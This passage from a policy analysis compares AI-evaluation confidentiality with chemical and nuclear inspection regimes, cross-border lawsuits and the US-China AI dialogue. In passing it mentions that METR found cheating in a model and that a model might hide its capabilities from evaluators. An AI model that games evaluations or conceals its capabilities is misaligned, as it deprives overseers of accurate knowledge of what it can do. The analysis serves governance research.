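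The OPCW's deputy director-general, Odette Melono, led the inquiry with help from two outsiders, according to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses over about seven months and blamed two former inspectors for what the agency called "deliberate and premeditated" breaches, according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. Both men declined to take part. One had left the organisation in August 2018 but kept approaching its staff about the case. *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*, in Arab News, reports that the inquiry dismissed the engineering assessment as a personal document based on incomplete information, and that both men might face legal action.

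The OPCW traced this leak without a court. But the leak was easier to trace than a theft of company secrets would be, because the document appeared in public and few people could have supplied it. The case also shows that inspectorates have the same problem with confidentiality rules that evaluators have with NDAs. Whether or not the engineering assessment was right, the rule that protects a factory's secrets also covered a disagreement among inspectors about a finding. Supporters of Russia and Syria called the two men whistle-blowers, while the OPCW stood by its findings and treated the disclosures as serious misconduct.

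### What an inspected state can hide, correct and block

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member that suspects another of cheating demand a challenge inspection of a particular site. No state is publicly known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody has tested the rules in a real confrontation. They are still the most detailed model of how an accused state might admit inspectors without revealing unrelated secrets.

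*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable and the limits on who may attend. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. It may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, while they watch the exits. They have 84 hours to inspect unless the state agrees to more. No citizen of the accused or the accusing state may be on the team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the observer's access depends on the accused state's agreement. The treaty deliberately assigns inspections to people from other countries, so they do not resemble an American government evaluator testing a Chinese model.

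Inside the site, the two sides negotiate managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let the inspected party protect unrelated secrets. Suppose the site is a pesticide factory with a secret catalyst. Its staff can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also insist that the inspectors' instruments show only whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. The inspectors would then learn whether the factory had traces of nerve agent, but not how the catalyst works.

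The state must also make every reasonable effort to show that the covers hide nothing forbidden, for example by lifting part of one or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The IAEA's model protocol has a similar rule. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the arrangements must still allow the agency to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

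The host also controls much of the evidence-gathering. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, the host can check the inspectors' equipment at the border and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description. Its own staff normally take the photographs and samples that the inspectors request. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, and the host can keep part of every sample, so it can repeat an analysis it disputes. It may watch everything the inspectors do. It can reject individual inspectors, but only before it receives notice of a particular inspection.

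The host has less power over the report. After an ordinary inspection, the host sees the preliminary findings within a day and the final report within ten days, and the organisation attaches any written comments from the host. The treaty's version of an accuracy check may serve readers better than the developers' version, because readers see the finding and the objection side by side instead of a text the two parties settled in private.

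A state that has undergone a challenge inspection can also ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons from the final report before it circulates more widely. The OPCW grants such requests where possible, but at its own discretion, whereas Anthropic judges its own redactions.

The inspected state cannot veto the findings. If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant after consulting the state, OPCW policy forbids the state to object to including it in the preliminary findings. After a challenge inspection, the accusing state receives the preliminary report at the same stage as the inspected state. The final report must assess how much access the inspectors got, which works like the redaction statement at the top of the Hugging Face report.

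OPCW inspection reports are confidential, and the organisation's policy requires the Director-General to seek a state's written consent before releasing confidential information about it beyond the OPCW and its member governments. The state may not refuse in order to escape its obligations, and the members can take up the question collectively. In practice, though, an inspected state has close to a veto over publication, although it cannot block what other governments learn. METR's reports on OpenAI's models, by contrast, are meant for the public. If the United States and China adopted the OPCW's rules for AI, their governments might learn a good deal about each other's models while everyone else learned almost nothing.

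### When the finding is the secret

Most inspections start from a declaration. For example, each year a state lists its relevant chemical plants and what they do, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check, according to guidance for companies from DESNZ, the British energy department. AI developers have no comparable list of what their models can do, and often don't know, so part of an evaluator's job is to find out.

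Inspectors also look for undeclared activity, which makes the difference less sharp. IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared sites almost completely missed a large covert weapons programme, which other inspections revealed only after the 1991 Gulf War. That failure led to the model additional protocol of 1997 (Kerr and Nikitin 2017), under which inspectors can take environmental samples at places a state never declared as nuclear sites. But they still know what they are looking for. They can recognise a particle of highly enriched uranium by its signature without learning anything about how to build a better centrifuge.

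Managed access works because an inspector can usually separate the violation from the secret. The pesticide factory's operators can cover its catalyst and still prove that it makes no nerve agent. Suppose that Chinese government evaluators test an American model and discover that it can find unknown flaws in a widely used operating system. The developer can't hide the secret while showing the finding, because they are the same thing. The transcripts would contain the flaws, and even from a one-sentence summary Beijing would learn that such a model is possible and roughly how far ahead the developer is. The OPCW protects unrelated secrets by leaving them out of the notes and the report, but doing that here would remove the result.

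A treaty could reduce the problem by copying the rule on chemical samples. The two governments would agree on a list of dangerous capabilities, and the evaluators would report only "yes" or "no" for each. A "no" would reveal little, but it would be less reliable than a clean chemical sample because a model might have hidden what it could do. A "yes" would still be valuable to a rival government. The list would also omit anything the governments had not thought of, which would probably have included the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

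The rules on inspection equipment are even harder to apply to AI testing. An inspected state can examine an inspector's chemical detector, which reassures the state and leaves the detector just as effective at the next factory. The same openness would ruin many AI tests by revealing the questions to the developer, unless hardware such as a secure enclave could hide them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure. They are fairly optimistic about checking rules on what data centres compute, which they think could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They are more guarded about agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. Such agreements depend mainly on whether the recipient can credibly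 show that it won't use the knowledge against the sender, and they expect technical tools to help only marginally in the next few years. An evaluation by a rival government seems closer to sharing knowledge than to checking a rule, at least when it finds something.

The table compares each main term of evaluators' contracts with the nearest treaty provision. "Equivalent" means the provision does roughly the same job in its own field, not that it already applies to AI.

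| Contract term | Nearest treaty provision | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps the developer's information secret | IAEA standard agreement, paragraph 5; OPCW staff secrecy agreements | Equivalent |
| The developer's information is confidential by definition | A state can designate what it supplies as confidential, but not to conceal a violation | Equivalent |
| The evaluator passes nothing on without consent | Originator control between allies; limits on release by the IAEA and OPCW | Equivalent, but no US–China agreement on classified information is publicly known |
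| The evaluator uses the information only for the agreed work | Convention members may use OPCW information only for the convention's purposes | Partial: outsiders can hardly check how a government uses it |
| The developer can sue the evaluator's organisation | The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff; the IAEA's standard agreement refers claims to international law | Absent at the OPCW, partial at the IAEA |
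| Individual leakers face penalties | Discipline, loss of entitlements and waiver of immunity | Partial: prosecution depends on a national government |
| The developer limits access to the model | Managed access under both systems | Equivalent, but the state must offer other proof |
| The developer checks the draft for errors | The OPCW attaches the inspected state's comments to the report | Equivalent |
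| The developer redacts confidential passages | The inspected state proposes changes and the OPCW decides | Partial |
| The developer can veto the findings | The inspected state can't remove a fact that inspectors consider relevant | Absent |
| The developer can veto publication | OPCW policy calls for the state's written consent before confidential information leaves the organisation and its members | Partial: other governments still see the findings |
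| The evaluator keeps its test questions from the developer, where a contract allows it | The inspected state may check equipment and watch every activity | Absent |
| The parties agree how to handle an unexpected dangerous capability | Inspectors report facts relevant to the treaty and leave out unrelated secrets | Absent |

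## What takes the place of courts and repeated dealings between states?

A developer can sue an evaluator based in its own city, or stop inviting one it no longer trusts. Both threats are weaker against a foreign government. Suppose an American developer lets a Chinese government evaluator test an unreleased model under an NDA. The evaluator's staff learn part of the training method and pass it to a Chinese company. The developer can prove this and estimates its loss at $500 million.

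### Suing the foreign government at home

The developer would first think of suing in California, but sovereign immunity normally prevents one country's courts from hearing a case against a foreign state. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 allows some exceptions, including one for commercial activity. That exception covers an act abroad if the act is connected with the foreign state's commercial activity and has a direct effect in the United States.

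Under the statute, judges decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina acted commercially when it issued bonds, because private companies issue bonds too. It didn't matter that Argentina was trying to stabilise its currency.

The developer would argue that private firms sign NDAs and test software every day. China would reply that the case is about a state gathering intelligence, which private firms don't do. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument and held Qatar immune from a suit accusing it of hacking an American businessman's emails. The developer's lawyers would therefore stress the broken contract and play down the spying, but it is hard to predict whether that would work. A written waiver of immunity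 in the NDA would remove most of the doubt, if the evaluator's government agreed to sign one.

Even if the developer won, it would struggle to collect. A state's property is more broadly immune from seizure than the state is from being sued. American courts can't seize an embassy, military property or, without an explicit waiver, a central bank's reserves. Unless the state has agreed to more, they can usually seize only commercial property connected with the claim, and a Chinese testing agency probably owns no such property in the United States. Chinese state-owned companies have American assets, but the law presumes that those companies are separate from the government.

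In 2020 Missouri sued China over the covid pandemic. An appeals court let the state pursue one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, under the commercial-activity exception to sovereign immunity. China didn't defend the case, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. China rejected the judgment, so Missouri looked for Chinese government property to seize. The city of Wuhan and two Chinese research institutions then sued Missouri in a Wuhan court for about $50 billion.

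A Chinese developer whose secrets leaked from CAISI, the American government evaluator, would face similar obstacles if it sued at home. China used to give foreign states almost complete immunity, but its Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, also has an exception for commercial activity. Chinese judges must consider the purpose of an activity as well as its nature, so an agency that tests models for national security would have a better claim to immunity in Beijing than in California. The law also lets China reduce a state's immunity if that state gives China less immunity than the law provides. An American ruling against a Chinese evaluator could therefore make American evaluators easier to sue in China.

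### Suing in the other country

The American developer could instead sue in Beijing, where the evaluator has its staff and money. Foreign-state immunity would not apply, because China would be a defendant in its own courts. Chinese law allows suits against government agencies, but it excludes acts of state in areas such as national defence and foreign affairs. The government could put the evaluation in that category or classify the evidence. The Communist Party also leads China's courts, and in 2017 the chief justice publicly told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. A large award against a security-related agency seems very unlikely.

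A Chinese developer suing the US government would have a better chance, though not a good one. The government can be sued over many contracts in the Court of Federal Claims, but a foreign company can sue there only if its own country gives Americans a comparable right. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss cases that can't proceed without that evidence. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

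### Arbitration against a government

An arbitration clause solves the first half of the problem. Under American law, a state that agreed to arbitrate a dispute has no immunity when someone asks a court to confirm the award, and China's new law has a similar exception for commercial disputes. If the NDA sent disputes to arbitrators in Singapore, the developer could win there and take the award to court in any New York Convention country where the Chinese government has property.

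The parties would again argue over whether their dispute is commercial, however, because the United States and China both apply the convention only to disputes that their own law treats as commercial. The convention also doesn't remove a state's immunity from seizure, so the developer would still have to find property that isn't immune.

Collecting an award from a state can take a long time. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman, won an award of about $2.35 million against Russia in 1998, after Russia took over his security business. He spent more than a decade collecting it, largely from Russian state buildings in Cologne and Stockholm. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won a $50 billion award against Russia in 2014. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to that award in October 2025, but Russia still hadn't paid.

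A government evaluator might also refuse the arbitration clause. An American agency needs formal guidance, written in consultation with the Attorney General, before it can use binding arbitration. Neither government would want private arbitrators reading its files on what a model can do in a cyberattack.

### Asking its own government to complain

As a last resort, the developer can ask the US government to take up its claim against the other country. International law lets a government do this for its own companies, normally after they have tried the other country's courts. The government can refuse, and if it agrees, it controls the claim and can settle it for whatever it likes.

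The United States and China have settled claims over seized property once on a large scale. China seized American property after the 1949 revolution, and a US commission recognised about $197 million in claims. In 1979 the two governments settled them for $80.5 million, or 41 cents on the dollar, while restoring relations and trade. The owners had waited about 30 years, and the timing depended on what the two governments wanted from each other.

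Washington would also have to name the rule that China had broken. International law has no clear ban on peacetime spying. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Three years later the United States accused China of breaking the promise and China denied it, but the two countries had not agreed on a judge to settle such disputes.

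### Courts for states

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only if both have consented. A state can consent for a single case, through a treaty that covers the subject, or through a general declaration. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force, and they have no treaty that would let the court hear a dispute over model testing.

The United States withdrew its declaration in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels and the mining of its harbours. The court ruled against the United States in 1986. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. In 2005 it also left the protocol that let the court hear disputes about consular rights, after losing a case over Mexican prisoners on death row. China cancelled the previous government's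 declaration in 1972 and has never made its own. It has defied fewer of the court's judgments than the United States, mainly because it has never allowed the court to decide a case against it.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members, including both countries, to protect trade secrets, but the loser of a case can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The appeals body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. Successive US administrations have argued that the body exceeded its powers. When a WTO panel found in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, the United States appealed and kept the tariffs.

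China has joined a group of World Trade Organization members that settle their appeals by arbitration. In 2025 it lost a case there to the European Union over Chinese court orders that barred patent holders from suing abroad. The United States isn't in the group, so the two countries can't use this arbitration for disputes with each other.

China's best-known refusal concerns the South China Sea. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention doesn't cover. The tribunal decided it could hear most of the case, and in July 2016 it found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea. China called the award null and void and has carried on as before.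 The United States regularly urges China to obey the award, but it has never joined the convention itself, so nobody could bring such a case against it.

China and the United States do sometimes comply with WTO rulings. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a case in 2014. The United States lost repeatedly to Canada and Mexico over a requirement that meat labels show where the animal was raised. In December 2015 the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to impose about $1 billion a year in retaliatory tariffs, and Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork within weeks. The ruling mattered, but Congress had kept the requirement through years of unfavourable rulings and acted only when American exporters were about to face the tariffs.

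### Reciprocity

States without a court rely on reciprocity, in which each state treats the other the way it is treated. In the simplest kind, they exchange the same thing, such as one inspection for another, and if one side stops, the other does too.

A state can also retaliate for a wrong. In July 2020 the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, which it accused of spying and stealing intellectual property. Within days China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu. Such retaliation punishes the other government, but it doesn't recover a stolen secret or compensate the company that lost it.

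Linkage means that a state ties its behaviour on one subject to the other side's behaviour on another. In the autumn of 2025, the United States extended its export blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two sides then suspended these measures as part of a trade truce. Linkage lets a state retaliate even when it has nothing of the same kind to withhold, but it also means that an agreement can collapse over a dispute about something else.

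### New START's inspections and how they ended

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, is the best recent example of reciprocal inspection. It limited each side's long-range nuclear weapons and let each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.

In the most intrusive kind of inspection, American inspectors arrived in Russia at short notice and then named the base they wanted to see. The Russians told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors picked one missile, a Russian crew opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the objects inside. Covers hid the shape of the warheads, but the inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that an object the Russians called non-nuclear really was. Russian inspectors did the same at American bases.

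Between February 2011 and March 2020 the two sides carried out 328 inspections. Each side used its full quota in each of the first nine years, for a combined 324, and they carried out four more early in the tenth. They also sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. Relations were poor for most of this time, but the inspections continued, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

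The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of covid and never resumed them. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused an American request to restart. It argued that sanctions on flights and visas kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so inspections would no longer be equal. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

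The United States responded in kind. It stopped sending Russia its detailed data in March 2023, and in June it stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It offered to reverse these measures if Russia resumed compliance with the treaty, but Russia did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

These are the last figures that the two sides exchanged, from September 2022.

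| | Treaty limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

The threat of losing inspections kept them going for nine years, while both sides wanted them. The threat stopped working when Russia decided that putting pressure on Washington over Ukraine mattered more. The United States then retaliated by ending what was left of the exchange, but this did not bring back what Russia had withdrawn. Both governments said they would stay within the limits after the suspension, and satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, so each kept a rough idea of what the other had.

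China was never part of New START. However, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

### Why the same exchange is weaker for software

An inspector who counts ten warheads on a missile learns a number that will go out of date and can't be used to build a missile. But an evaluator who learns how a developer trained its model, or finds an attack that defeats its safeguards, may have something another company can use immediately, and ending the exchange afterwards doesn't undo that.

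Breaches are also harder to detect. When Russia refused an inspection, the United States knew the same day. But a developer may never learn that an evaluator has leaked its training method, and the developer's government can't retaliate for a leak that nobody has noticed.

Suppose that two governments test one of each other's models every three months, and that each test is worth $10 million to the government that runs it. Ten years of tests would be worth $400 million to each government. A government that stole a training method worth $500 million would come out ahead even if it were certain to get caught and lose all 40 tests. If the chance of getting caught were one in five, the expected loss would fall to $80 million. The same condition for keeping a promise applied to private evaluators, except that a court might add damages to their losses.

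The two sides would also have trouble agreeing on what counts as an equal exchange. American and Russian missiles were similar enough to count one for one, but a test of a leading AI model reveals more than a test of one that is a year behind, so the leading developer would reveal more in the same number of visits. The American and Russian governments also owned the warheads they exposed, whereas most of the secrets in an AI model belong to a company. If Beijing punished an American leak by shutting out American evaluators, the Chinese developer that had lost its secret would get nothing.

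Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what the model inside can do. If model inspections stopped, each government would therefore know very little about the other side's unreleased models, apart from what its spies could find out.

In some respects software makes reciprocity easier. A developer that provides access over the internet can cut it off in seconds, while the New START dispute took months. The exchanges can also start small, perhaps with a few hundred prompts on one agreed subject, and deepen gradually, as they do with private evaluators. New models appear every few months, so there would be many rounds of exchange. But the arrangement would break down if one government believed the next model would give it a lasting lead, because that government would then have much less reason to care about later rounds.

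Linking model testing to other agreements, such as trade deals, could raise the stakes. A government that would risk losing 40 model tests to steal a training method might not risk losing a trade deal. But Washington or Beijing would have to be willing to endanger that deal over one company's secret, and might not be able to prove the secret was stolen.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The US and China began their AI talks within their trade talks. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

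Having trade negotiators handle AI makes it easy to link AI to other trade issues, but the two sides left out at least one obvious link. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the September proposal did not include American export controls on AI chips. Omitting them made the proposal easier to agree on, but it also excluded what is probably China's biggest grievance about AI.

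Later that week Trump and Xi met at the White House and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The American one uses the administration's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions inspections, access to models or a penalty for failing to report an incident.

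Bessent described the channel as an emergency hotline. He wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

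A hotline is easier to sustain than an exchange of secrets, because a government that warns its rival of a runaway AI agent may also be protecting itself. But a warning can embarrass the sender or reveal what its models can do, so each side will be tempted to wait. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

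On 10 November, shortly before the next meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would involve comparing methods, so each government could explain how it tests for hacking skills, for example, without giving the other access to a model.

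It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific summit. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor model testing.

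Neither government is known to have announced a round of dialogue separate from the leaders' conversation, or an agreement on testing. Officials may have held a session without announcing it, or counted that conversation as the November exchange. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. A photo caption with the piece still described the next round as scheduled for November.

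Conditions were not encouraging for an exchange of secrets. A new American rule restricting China's access to AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The same article quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, on what Beijing has learned from dealing with Washington: "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once." He expects China to move step by step. This suits reciprocity because a government that delivers in stages can stop if the other side cheats, but it works better for goods such as soybeans than for a training method.

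The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the truce fails, the AI dialogue could fail with it, as the New START inspections did over the war in Ukraine.

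## When have American and Chinese authorities seen the other side's company secrets?

American inspectors have read the files of Chinese auditors, and a Chinese state body has read the source code of Windows. Chinese security companies have received early warnings of flaws in Microsoft's products, and nuclear scientists from the two countries once exchanged visits and techniques. None of these cases involved an AI model, but they show what each side was willing to reveal, what it wanted in return and what happened when one side suspected the other of cheating. The closest case to a government testing a rival's technology was in Britain, where evaluators with British security clearances examined the code of the Chinese company Huawei.

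### American audit inspectors in Hong Kong

A company that sells shares on an American exchange needs an auditor to check its accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those auditors. Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a possible template for overseeing auditors of AI developers. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and why it accepted the company's figures. These papers can include contracts, customer lists and other material the company would never publish.

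For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. They cited laws on state secrets, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). They also insisted on reviewing working papers before the Americans saw them, according to a 2021 PCAOB report quoted by Thomson Reuters. Other countries had similar legal requirements, yet the PCAOB had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, so secrecy laws alone don't explain the deadlock.

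In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting firms for refusing to hand over working papers. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade it. A judge ordered a six-month suspension for four of them in 2014, but they appealed and settled a year later for $500,000 each.

Congress increased the pressure with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were obstructing it, the SEC would ban trading in the companies that the affected firms audited. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021, when roughly 250 Chinese companies were listed on American exchanges.

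On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the terms the PCAOB (2022) announced, it alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its staff would see complete working papers, could keep what they needed, and could question anyone who had worked on the audits. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the agreement granted this access "on paper" and sent a team to find out whether they would get it in practice.

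More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, inspecting a total of eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, from mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) explains that they deliberately picked from the kinds of audit China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit. They read thousands of unredacted pages. They also asked the Chinese authorities to transfer documents halfway through and again at the end, to test whether the deliveries would be on time, and both were.

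In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which lifted the immediate threat of a trading ban. Its inspectors had found numerous potential deficiencies in the audits, about what they usually find on a first visit to a country. The PCAOB planned regular inspections from early 2023 and could reverse its decision at any time if China obstructed it again. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Congress cut the time before a ban from three years to two.

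Williams credited the law, saying in a statement (PCAOB, 2022) that the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had a reason to flatter Congress, but the timing supports her. More than ten years of negotiation had failed before the law passed, and China signed 20 months after it did. The claim that nothing was missing from the files rests on the PCAOB's own tests.

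The threat worked only on companies that wanted to stay listed, because a company could leave the market rather than risk its secrets. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave reasons such as cost and low trading volumes, though many observers connected the decision to the audit dispute.

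China also kept some control over how the access worked. Its securities regulator helped supply the documents and arranged for witnesses, and the fieldwork took place in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. The American law that created the PCAOB restricts what it can reveal about its investigations. The material was also easier to share than an AI model would be. An inspector can report that an auditor failed to check a company's revenue without naming any customers, and a rival would learn little it could use.

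### Windows source code in Beijing

Source code is the text that programmers write and can read. A government that depends on Windows has good reason to want to read its source code, to check for hidden back doors. The same access would also let it look for mistakes to exploit in an attack.

In February 2003 Microsoft agreed to show its source code to the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), a state body that tests and certifies security products. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, briefed President Jiang Zemin on the deal. Microsoft (2003) described a free programme in which officials would use a smart card to view the code over a secure online connection, subject to licence restrictions. They could also visit Microsoft's headquarters and talk to its engineers. Russia, NATO and Britain had joined the programme a month earlier.

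The agreement let CNITSEC bring in other agencies for research on information security. That September it opened a review laboratory in Beijing, where seven more organisations signed up for controlled access. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) names them, including research institutes attached to government ministries and security companies such as Beijing Topsec and Venus. Microsoft signed the papers for these additions itself, but within seven months access had still grown from one state body to eight organisations, some of which sold security products of their own.

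Microsoft showed governments its source code to win customers. Many governments were considering Linux and other open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) reports that observers widely saw the programme as an attempt to slow that trend. China was also a fast-growing market where pirated copies of Windows were common. Microsoft planned to invest $750 million there between 2003 and 2005, according to InternetNews' *Gates Lets China Peek Through Windows*.

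In a June 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats wrote that the Chinese government may have used this access to develop attacks on Windows (The Register, *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'*, 2010). They named Topsec, one of the companies in the laboratory, and alleged that CNITSEC worked with private hackers. They also described Topsec as a spin-off of CNITSEC, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Hacks Described in Secret U.S. Cables* (2010).

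This is an allegation, and the published accounts of the cable do not identify an attack that depended on the source code. It would be hard to prove even if true. An attack by someone who found a flaw by reading the source code can look the same as one by a hacker who found it through trial and error. Microsoft could control who read the code and how, but it couldn't tell what they did with what they learned. The chance of detection, discussed earlier as part of an evaluator's temptation, was therefore close to zero.

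Despite the allegation, Microsoft opened a "transparency center" in Beijing in 2016, where government experts could review its code. Perhaps Microsoft doubted the allegation or thought the Chinese market was worth the risk.

### Early warnings about software flaws

Microsoft usually releases patches for flaws in its software on a fixed day each month. Criminals then study each patch to work out the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about some flaws in advance, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so that their products can block attacks from the start.

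About 100 companies in Microsoft's program receive vulnerability details up to five days before the public, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Members sign a nondisclosure agreement, and their contract forbids them to take part in attacks. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that break these terms. The information is very useful to an attacker during those few days because nobody outside Microsoft has the patch.

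In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPtech, from its programme for sharing vulnerability details with security firms. The company had leaked proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. The leak was unusually easy to trace because recognisable code turned up outside the programme.

What happened in 2025 is less clear. Microsoft notified members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft says hackers were trying to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July, the day before it published its patches. The attackers eventually broke into more than 400 systems, including some at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons.

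Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the warnings to build the attack. He based this on the dates and on the large share of attacks coming from China, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft investigated but named no member, and no one has publicly proved a leak. A leak could also have come from inside Microsoft. ProPublica found that a team of Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though this doesn't show that any of them leaked anything. Microsoft replied that an American engineer supervised the team.

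According to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), Microsoft cut back advance notice of flaws in July 2025 for members in countries that require companies to report them to the government, which would include China. Microsoft didn't wait for proof, and these members lost their early access whether or not they had kept their promises. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. According to Windows Central, they would now get a general written description instead of working code, and only when Microsoft released the patch.

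The Chinese rule, a regulation on software vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021, requires companies that make network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. It encourages anyone else who finds a flaw to report it to one of several state platforms, including a database run by CNITSEC, the body that had read the Windows source code. So a Chinese security company that hears about a flaw in SharePoint may have no strict duty under this rule to report it. But a company that needs government licences and contracts might find the encouragement hard to ignore, and Microsoft couldn't see whether it had reported the flaw.

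### The nuclear laboratories

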